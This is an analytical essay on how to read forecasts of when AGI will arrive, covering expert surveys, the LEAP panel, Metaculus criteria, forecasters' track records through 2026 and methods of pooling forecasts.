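An AI company could test whether a shortage of chips is limiting its research. It could randomly assign some research teams many more AI agents and others more compute for experiments, then compare what they achieve after three months. If the teams with extra agents achieve little, the cap is close and Erdil's odds look more plausible than Kokotajlo's, but if they achieve nearly as much as the teams with extra compute, the cap is further off. The result would apply only to the numbers of agents and amounts of compute tested, so the company would have to repeat the experiment as its AI improved.

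The argument over adoption will take longer to settle, because Kokotajlo's claim that the economy would transform in about a year applies only after superintelligence exists. Software engineering may give early evidence. Narayanan expects that engineers will eventually spend most of their time working out what clients need while AI writes the code, and that the industry will take decades to reorganize around this. If the industry has reorganized by 2030, his timescale was wrong for the field where AI is easiest to adopt, and the next step would be to check hospitals and courts.

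## What expert surveys and panels measure

Few people can judge whether a shortage of chips will hold back automated research, so many ask what experts think. The answer depends heavily on which experts were asked, how the question was worded and the year. In one survey of 2,778 AI researchers, two descriptions of nearly the same event received median forecasts 69 years apart.

### The Expert Survey on Progress in AI

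That survey is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2023 wave, the organisers collected the names of everyone who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. According to *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), they found email addresses for 92% of these researchers. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 15% of their owners replied. The 2022 wave covered only two of the conferences and got 738 replies, a response rate of 17%.

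The organisers tried to keep people's opinions from affecting who took part. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". In a pilot, they also offered payment to one random group of about 1,000 researchers and not to another. Payment raised the response rate, so they offered everyone $50.

The survey software shows each respondent only some of the questions, and it chooses both the questions and their wording at random. In 2023, 1,714 people answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 answered one about the full automation of labor (FAOL). Because respondents were assigned at random, any large difference between the two sets of answers must come from the questions.

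### Nearly the same event, 69 years apart

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is reached when machines can beat human workers at every task, and full automation of labor (FAOL) is reached when machines could be built to perform every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Respondents to both questions are told to ignore work where being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility rather than adoption.

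*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) reports a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but a 50% chance of FAOL only by 2116. The gap was also more than sixty years in 2016 and 2022. This is surprising because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards.

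Nobody knows why the HLMI and FAOL answers differ. In the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) list several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Some may have estimated when AI would be adopted, although the question told them not to. Before answering about all occupations, the FAOL group also had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated.

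Fear of disruption can't be the main reason that forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) are later than those for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Adamczewski (2024) calculates in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the combined forecast for FAOL reaches 20% only in 2051, so it is below 20% in 2047, when the forecast for HLMI is 50%. For disruption alone to explain this gap, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance that something halts science before 2047, even if such a disruption always prevented automation. That seems far too pessimistic for a group of working scientists.

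The prompts about particular jobs are a more plausible cause. People can easily imagine AI doing "every task" in the abstract, but find it harder when they have just pictured a surgeon at work. If so, the FAOL answers might be the more considered ones. But when people wrote in a job likely to be among the last to be automated, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics, which looks like a poor choice by late 2026.

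Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they joined it. Extending that pace gives a third estimate, a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for FAOL. However, each answer covers only one area, and general intelligence requires even the slowest area to reach human level.

Adamczewski found that people quote the survey's date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) far more often than its date for full automation of labor (FAOL). He suggests combining the two. His method gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Combining them makes it harder to quote only the answer that suits an argument, but the average of two contradictory answers isn't necessarily closer to the truth than either.

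Any single date also hides how much the respondents disagree. On Adamczewski's combined measure, the middle half of them gave chances ranging from 1% to 60% by 2048. The FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two clusters, one near zero and the other near certainty, so few respondents hold a view close to the average. Respondents didn't seem to realise how much they disagreed, as only 10% said their view on the date of HLMI differed "a lot" from the typical AI researcher's.

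### Asking for a year or for a probability

The organisers also varied the form of the timing questions. Half the respondents gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having arrived. The other half gave the chance that it would arrive within certain periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a settled probability distribution would give matching answers to both. These are the median raw answers, from Adamczewski:

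| Milestone | People asked for years: time until a 50% chance | People asked for probabilities: chance within 20 years | People asked for probabilities: chance within the longest period |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 20 years | 30% | 50% within 40 years |
| FAOL | 70 years | 2% | 10% within 50 years |

The median researcher gave either a 50% or a 30% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2043, depending on how the question was asked. Among people from the same pool who gave probabilities for full automation of labor (FAOL), the median chance by that year was 2%.

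Grace and colleagues don't know which form of question gives more accurate answers, and they weight the two equally. Each may bias answers differently. Asking for the year by which something is 90% likely assumes that it will happen, while listing periods that end at 40 or 50 years may suggest that those are the reasonable ones to consider.

A forecast that changes this much with the wording is a poor guide to the actual date. It can still show how opinion is moving, because the organisers have kept the questions almost identical between surveys. The median for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year. The extra conferences don't explain this shift, since researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's. Even the wording that produces later forecasts gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years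 from both wordings combined in 2022.

Two of the survey's questions bear on the dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil. Some respondents judged the argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. Their median answer was "about even chance" that this is broadly correct. Other respondents, told to assume that HLMI exists, gave a median probability of only 20% to a dramatic speed-up, such as a tenfold one, within two years. The shorter period explains some of the difference. The answers give some support to both men but do not settle their dispute.

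### How old the answers are

The final version of the 2023 survey results appeared in a journal in October 2025, two years after researchers had answered. They responded less than a year after ChatGPT's release and before OpenAI had released any reasoning model. Citing the 2025 paper without the survey date may give the impression that researchers still expected HLMI in 2047 after a year of coding agents.

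AI Impacts ran the next wave in 2024, but its FAQ still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. By December 2026 the answers are about two years old. The respondents hadn't seen GPT-5 or the AI mathematics of 2026, so their figures describe opinion in 2024. If researchers changed their minds as quickly in 2025 and 2026 as they did between 2022 and 2023, the forecast dates could differ from current opinion by a decade or more.

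### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) avoids some of this delay by polling the same people every month. It started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it until 2028. The panel began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

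LEAP uses "experts" in a different sense from the AI Impacts survey. More than a third of LEAP's experts work on policy, and fewer than a quarter are academic or other non-industry computer scientists. FRI chose many of them, such as professors at leading universities, for their standing, while AI Impacts wrote to every author it could reach, regardless of seniority.

The mix of experts seems to matter less than one might expect. When FRI compared the four kinds of expert in pairs across LEAP's early questions, about 8% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. LEAP can therefore show that economists and computer scientists largely agree. But only 20 of the industry members worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, which is too few to show whether people at the leading companies forecast differently.

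In spring 2026, FRI asked the panel about AGI, which it defined as an affordable commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 across economically useful, non-physical tasks.

The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date, if it happens, was 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047. FRI asked the LEAP panel for a year, and in the AI Impacts survey that format produced earlier dates than asking for the chance of AGI by a given year. If FRI had asked for the chance of AGI by 2040 or 2050, the answers might well have implied a later date.

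In the same wave, the Forecasting Research Institute also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave, on average, a 35% chance to the top two levels, where AI would matter at least as much as agriculture, but the AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Panellists may reasonably think that AI can transform society without meeting such a strict definition of AGI. In that case, the 2050 date is a poor guide to when the large effects begin.

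### Predicting what the panel will say

FRI asked whether and when most of the panel will agree that such a system exists. That date could differ by years from when the system first exists. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, and nobody is likely to test them all, so a panellist could reasonably withhold agreement because of a single profession. Experts might also agree too early, impressed by a system that later fails at ordinary work, but delay seems more likely because the definition is so strict. FRI plans to end the panel in 2028, so a vote in 2050 is hypothetical, and forecasters have to imagine who would be voting.

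FRI's summary omits most of this. Its heading gives a median forecast that AGI "will occur by 2050", without mentioning the vote or the 20% chance that the vote never happens. A footnote in the post defines AGI as a system that beats "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a higher standard of skill than the 90th percentile. A reader relying on the heading and footnote would misunderstand which event the 2050 forecast refers to.

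A similar question had already led to a mistake in 2025. For its first wave, FRI wrote three scenarios for the end of 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid one, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. Experts' average answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which FRI misreported in November as the chance experts gave it of happening.

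But 23% was a predicted share of the vote. A panellist could answer 23% while being sure that most of the panel will reject the rapid scenario, just as a pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. Another panellist could answer 23% because they see a 46% chance that half the panel will choose the scenario and a 54% chance that nobody will. The average answer is therefore compatible with any probability from zero to 46% that at least half the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

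Readers pointed out the mistake, and one of the report's authors at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. By early December, FRI had corrected both the report and its announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the scenario. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still reported "only a 23% chance" in a blog post that month.

Critics also objected that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress. In it, AI can handle roughly half of freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person about eight hours, and panellists could not choose a slower scenario. The author replied, correctly, that "best matching" covers slower outcomes too, but a scenario labelled "slow" may still have influenced what people thought of as normal.

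FRI has a good reason to ask about votes, since scoring a forecast about "rapid progress" requires a judgment of whether it occurred, and a poll of the panel provides one. The 2026 AGI question keeps this advantage and avoids the earlier mistake by asking for a probability directly.

### What Metaculus would count

Metaculus settles its questions by written criteria. For its stricter AGI question, a single AI system has to pass four tests:

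- It must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine.
- It must assemble a complicated model car from instructions, using suitable robotic hardware.
- On a large set of exam questions, it must score at least 75% in every subject and 90% on average.
- It must solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

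Leading models can probably come close to passing the exam and programming tests already, so the date now depends mainly on the model car and the Turing test, and also on whether anyone runs all four tests on one system. The weaker question requires an easier Turing test, a set of language puzzles, a good score on a school mathematics exam and skill at an old Atari game, but no robotics.

| Question | Physical work | Standard of skill | Limit on cost | Date of answers | Median |
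|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Every task | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | October 2023 | 2047 |
| FAOL | Every occupation | Better than human workers | Cheaper than people | October 2023 | 2116 |
| LEAP's AGI | None | 90th-percentile professional, on 90% of tasks in each occupation | Five times the cost of human labour | April–May 2026 | 2050, if it happens |
| Metaculus "general AI system" | One assembly task | The four tests | None | Second half of 2026 | November 2030 |

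An AI could meet LEAP's standard without the robotic skill that Metaculus requires, or meet Metaculus's without the competence in every office job that LEAP requires. The two groups have never answered the same AGI question, so nobody can say how much of the twenty-year gap between their medians comes from the criteria rather than the people answering.

### Who answers, and what they stand to gain

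The most common objection to the AI Impacts survey is that 85% of the people it reached didn't reply. An article in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, argued that the results may have been biased towards alarm. A commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a forum post about the results, suspected that researchers who weren't worried about AI had ignored the email.

AI Impacts has a fairly good reply to concerns about selection bias. Few people quit the survey after seeing the questions, and those who had hardly thought about the social impact of very advanced AI gave the same median risk of human extinction as everyone else. But that comparison covers risk rather than dates, and people who think AGI is a fantasy might well decline to say when it will arrive.

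In a very small informal poll of people who hadn't replied, about 10% seemed to have declined because of their opinions. AI Impacts doubts that the true share is so high. If it were, these people would make up 8.5% of everyone invited. If they all thought HLMI would never come, then by a rough calculation, the date by which the whole group gave it a 50% chance would be the date by which the actual respondents gave it about 55%. That is less than ten years after 2047, a smaller change than the one caused by asking for probabilities instead of years.

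Other differences in who replied would make the survey's forecast later than if everyone invited had answered. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the rest, and they were somewhat less likely to take part.

A more serious limitation is that only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought a lot about when AI would become smarter than people. Enthusiasts are therefore unlikely to have dominated the survey, but it also means that most of the responses are quick guesses by people whose expertise lies elsewhere. This may be why the wording affects their answers so strongly.

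Open surveys attract very different respondents. A 2025 forecasting survey had 421 participants, most of whom heard about it on X or through a newsletter, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. About half expected HLMI by 2030. These participants follow AI closely, which might make them better informed, but many presumably follow it because they already think it will be important soon. Metaculus users also choose which questions to answer, so their forecasts may be biased in the same way.

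People in the field also have something to gain from particular answers. The head of an AI company needs investors to pay for chips and talented people to join, and both are easier to attract if AGI seems close. Company leaders also see unreleased models, so their forecasts may contain real information, but they might make much the same forecasts whether or not AGI was close. Suppose a chief executive would predict AGI within three years 90% of the time if it were coming by then, and 70% of the time if it weren't. A listener who had put the chance at 30% should raise it to only about 36% after hearing the prediction.

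Money can't fully explain short timelines inside AI companies. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and still has some of the shortest timelines of any prominent forecaster. But people who expected AGI soon were more likely to join these companies, so agreement among their staff is weaker evidence than it looks.

The same is true of safety researchers. Many chose their careers because they expected dangerous AI within their working lives, and their work would seem less urgent, and perhaps be harder to fund, if AGI were fifty years away. The AI Impacts survey received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, both of which support AI safety work. AI Impacts says it could easily have found money elsewhere, and that it spends much of its funding on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

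Academics have incentives to favour longer AGI timelines. They win recognition for new ideas, so they may find it easy to believe that AGI requires new ideas, and they risk looking foolish if they predict it too early. They also have far fewer chips than frontier companies and usually can't see unreleased models. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. With so few interviews, the difference may not hold for the field as a whole. Even if it does, incentives, access to information and researchers' choice of employer would each produce the same pattern, and a survey can't separate them.

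### A checklist for survey figures

1. Read the original question. Check whether the milestone includes physical work, how good the AI must be and what it may cost.
2. Look for conditions such as "if it happens" or "if science continues undisrupted", and find the probability that goes with them.
3. Check whether the number is a probability, a predicted share of votes or the share of respondents who hold a view.
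4. Find out whether people gave a year or a probability. If the organisers tried both, use both results.
5. Go by the date when people answered, not the date of publication.
6. Find out whom the organisers invited, how many replied and what those people stand to gain.
7. Look at the range of answers as well as the median.
8. Give more weight to a change between two waves with the same wording than to the date in either one.

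## What track records show so far

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but people who forecast AGI have also forecast test scores, company revenue and employment, and many of those forecasts can now be checked. In 2025 and 2026, most of these forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Earlier AI researchers, and several company heads more recently, overestimated how fast it would improve.

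### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 Todd compared the predictions of superforecasters, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with what had happened. Several of the forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
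| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Median LEAP expert: 14% in 2026. Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | 3.1 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
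| Share of work tasks that people do with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Two of these forecasts were out of date almost immediately. FRI noted that AI passed the forecast 14% soon after the poll closed in December 2025. In a spring 2026 poll, the panel forecast time horizons for the end of the year, and METR published the 3.1-hour result three days before the poll closed.

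Another forecast in the same poll can soon be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when the 80% horizon would reach eight hours. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster 2028 and the median member of the public 2037. If the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, the slower of METR's two rates, it will pass eight hours early in 2027.

The biggest forecasting error was in mathematics. The researchers' median forecast was about thirty years, but OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem came after 21 months. LEAP's experts were closer, but even they gave only a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who expected such results, and Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

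Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. He thinks a forecaster would have done well by expecting whatever the leaders promised in six months to take six to 18 months. This ranking may change, since superforecasters now expect AI to reach the eight-hour horizon two years earlier than the experts do.

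Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three fell inside the range he had given and two were much too slow. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores, treating a rise from 2% to 4% more like a rise from 10% to 12%, when on a steady exponential trend it is the same size as a rise from 10% to 20%.

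The forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities did much better at predicting its economic effects. Most of them, Todd included, expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and it hasn't had one. This was a fairly easy prediction, because GDP rarely departs far from its trend in two years.

### Why a survey about 2025 came closer

Epoch AI's review was more favorable. It covered an open survey of 421 people, most of them fairly new to the field, who had forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

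| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
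| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, somewhat too high on one and too low on the other two. OpenAI raised its rating of the risk from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which forecasters had given only a 30% chance. The revenue forecast was the worst. The organisers had supplied a starting figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure would have raised the forecast to only about $19 billion.

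FrontierMath appears in both reviews and explains much of the difference between them. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%. Todd, who answered months later, forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and he was more bullish than most of LEAP's panel. The two reviews largely agree about what AI did, but differ because they scored different people's forecasts. The survey mainly attracted people who expected AGI soon, while LEAP's panel is far more mixed.

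Many of the survey's participants were also lucky to answer after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that o3's score of 24% on FrontierMath had already beaten the median forecast for the end of 2025 among those who answered before the announcement. Those who answered later gave much higher forecasts. Without the announcement, the survey might have looked like another case of forecasters underestimating AI.

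The length of the forecasts matters too. The survey covered one year, while Todd's review includes forecasts for 2030 and 2054 and runs through most of 2026, when progress sped up again. Errors in the assumed growth rate compound, so a small error in a one-year forecast can become a large one over five years.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Neither review shows what happens when people with opposing views have to argue. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this between June and October 2022 with 169 people, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biology or existential risk in general. They first forecast alone, then joined online teams from their own group, and later debated with the other group. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they typically spent dozens of hours on it.

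The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For more distant questions, they rewarded people for predicting other participants' forecasts, because participants could not wait until 2100 to be paid. They also gave prizes for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the medians on AGI:

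| Question | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| The same by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| The same by 2100 | 75% | 85% | 87% |
| Median date of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (follow-up survey) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, and using his verdict meant the organisers didn't have to define AGI. "Advanced AI" meant a system that passes a test much like the one on Metaculus, with an old Atari game in place of the model car. Only five AI experts answered the Bostrom questions, so their column deserves little weight.

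The last row is hard to reconcile with the others. Superforecasters gave about a 20% chance of AGI by 2050, then a 13% chance by 2070 when the organisers asked again a few months later. The follow-up question defined AGI more strictly, as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or AI that transforms the world as much as that would. But it also allowed twenty more years, and many people answered after ChatGPT's release. Even careful forecasters with a stake in being accurate didn't have settled views about AGI.

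By 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. Experts had given probabilities of 21%, 25% and 44% to the scores language models reached on three benchmarks, while superforecasters had given 9%, 7% and 20%. AI also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Experts had put the chance of that at 8.6% and superforecasters at 2.3%.

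The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains, though, that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. The superforecasters' caution made them less accurate on AI but more accurate on green technology. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the price was $7.50. Superforecasters seem to have doubted every forecast of rapid technological change, and in this period AI was the technology where they were wrong to do so.

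Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but it didn't clearly beat extending the trend.

Months of argument hardly narrowed the gap between the groups' views. The Institute found that few people changed their minds, even among the most active. The spread of superforecasters' answers on the date of advanced AI shrank by 38%. Among AI experts it grew by 35%, though only nine of them answered.

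A long written exchange between tired strangers failed to resolve their disagreements about AI, but better conversations might do more. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, participants describe slow comment threads, waits of a week or more for a reply, and teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One commenter points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

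### Forecasts that came too early

AI progress can also be slower than people expect. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. In 1965 Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which would have meant AGI by 1985.

Simon was not unusual. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions". Today's forecasters are better off than Simon because they have measurements of computing power and AI ability that he lacked. But they can't determine from these measurements how much ability AGI requires, which is what Simon got wrong.

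More recent forecasts have also missed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and marked four as failures. One was deep learning founder Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

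Whether Altman was right is debatable. By September 2025 Anthropic's coding agent was already earning more than $500 million a year, as Lifland and Kokotajlo note, so companies were paying for agents to do at least one kind of work. Hinton's error is more instructive. AI did become good at reading scans, but that important task is only part of a radiologist's job, and AI still couldn't do the whole job. Forecasts of full automation could be too early for the same reason.

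The fourth failure fits Todd's rule about company leaders. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) records that this hadn't happened by September 2025. But Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions the previous month. So, at least at Anthropic, the forecast came true within 18 months, about a year later than Amodei predicted.

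### How *AI 2027* has fared

The predictions by Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also been slightly too early, and their record is easier to check because the scenario gives so many numbers with dates. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that progress on these measures had been about 65% as fast as predicted, so a year of predicted progress had taken about 18 months. The group raised its estimate to 75% in July and to 70–90% in August.

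The individual results behind that average vary widely. In the scenario, the best AI scored 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the real figure was 74.5%. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation four months later than predicted. Revenue, however, was higher than predicted. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

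If events were moving at 70–90% of the speed in *AI 2027*, superintelligence would arrive between spring 2028 and spring 2029 instead of at the end of 2027. The weakness of this calculation is that it slows every part of the scenario equally. The part that people can check so far mostly describes better agents and growing revenue, which many people who reject the ending also expected. The disputed part, in which AI speeds up AI research, takes place mainly in 2027.

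The percentage also calls for some caution because the forecasters graded their own predictions. In August they removed some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the rise from 65% may come from the change of questions. In February they found that time horizons were growing at 66% of the pace predicted by their originally published curve, which contained an error, and at 104% of the pace predicted by a curve from their actual model.

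Kokotajlo's record goes back further, to his 2021 essay *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then agents. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that the essay's technical forecasts held up, but its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly didn't. This is good evidence that Kokotajlo understands how AI develops. It is weaker evidence about whether governments will let development run at full speed, which his current forecasts assume.

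### Forecasts by AI systems

AI systems have become good forecasters. Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots trailed by 0.26 points per question, which is well within what chance could produce. In spring 2025, they trailed by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot, so the best individual people still have an edge.

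De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that the Forecasting Research Institute found the same near-equality in July on its own test, ForecastBench. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disagrees. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, it points out that its forecasters were still almost 50% more accurate than the nearest AI on questions taken from prediction markets. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it fairly notes that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones with plenty of data, and that the long-range questions are still open.

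Forecasting bots cannot settle the debate about AGI timelines. How far their skill declines on less ordinary questions is an open problem, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), and the question of when AGI will arrive is far from ordinary. The bots also draw on the same surveys and essays as everyone else, so their answers may largely repeat them.

### From test scores to AGI dates

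On AI progress, the experts in the 2022 tournament clearly did better than the superforecasters. How strong this evidence is depends on how independent the four AI questions were. If they were fully independent, we can multiply the probabilities each group gave to the four results. The experts' product is about 65 times as large as the superforecasters', which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

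But the questions weren't independent. Language models improved faster than expected, which raised the scores on all the benchmarks and helped to win the gold medal. If the four results were one surprise, the experts' advantage is only a factor of two to four, the same as for a single question. The actual advantage is somewhere between that and what four independent questions would give, probably nearer the low end. Todd's review has the same problem. Mathematics, programming and time horizons all depend on the same few models, so someone who happened to believe in the fast trend would have done well on all three.

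Track records can also mislead because some errors show up sooner than others. As of late 2026, a forecast that a milestone will arrive in 2054 can have been proven wrong only if the milestone has already arrived. If the forecast is too early, the error won't show for decades. Bold claims about the next year or two can fail within months, and these are the claims that make headlines. This helps explain why reviews of long forecasts find too much pessimism and reviews of executives' promises find too much hype.

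Reviewers' choice of questions adds to this. AI Forecast Ledger collects the most prominent public predictions, while about half the survey that Epoch AI reviewed concerned benchmarks related to AI research. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier contest had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated the growth of computing power and published research and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed predictions that 352 researchers had made six years earlier about 32 milestones, and judged the forecasts "just right" overall.

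We can't reliably correct the long forecasts for past error, because we don't know how large a correction to make. Todd's forecast of 97% on FrontierMath nearly came true in about a fifth of the time he had allowed. If LEAP's experts were wrong by the same factor about AGI, their median of 2050 would become 2031. The researchers who forecast 2054 for mathematics were wrong by a factor of about 17, which would move that median to late 2027. We also don't know whether AGI resembles mathematics at all. It might be more like replacing radiologists, which has taken longer than predicted.

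The hardest question is whether skill at short forecasts carries over to long ones. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (October 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions. Crowd forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. Those forecasts covered hours to years, not decades. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on short-run questions was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be.

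Epoch AI found something similar for AGI. Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 did very slightly worse on the 2025 questions than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be chance. People can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives Lifland and Ege Erdil as an example, since much of their disagreement is about whether benchmarks are a good guide to AGI.

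The record is strong evidence against the argument that AGI is distant because AI would take decades to solve hard mathematics or many years to master difficult programming. Anyone who relied on that argument should now expect AGI sooner. The record is much weaker evidence against the view that a shortage of chips or the messiness of ordinary jobs will slow things down, because few of the resolved questions concern either.

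Most of the questions that would show which of these people forecast better are still open. The Forecasting Research Institute will resolve one in 2030, based on whether Bostrom affirms that AGI exists. If he does, the AI experts will have done much better than the superforecasters, because they gave that outcome nine times the probability (9% against 1%). If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have done only slightly better, because they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

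## Ways of combining forecasts

No forecaster has a long enough record to settle whom to trust about AGI, so most people who need a forecast combine several, which forecasters call pooling. The same three opinions can produce 24% or 15% depending on the formula, and changing one opinion can cut one formula's result by almost two-thirds without affecting another's. Each formula also suits a different explanation of why the forecasters disagree.

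In a made-up example, Ana puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 55%, Ben at 15% and Carl at 3%.

### Three formulas, one example

The simplest method is to average the probabilities. If *n* people give probabilities *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ, the pooled forecast is (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *n*. For forecasts of 55%, 15% and 3%, this is about 24%.

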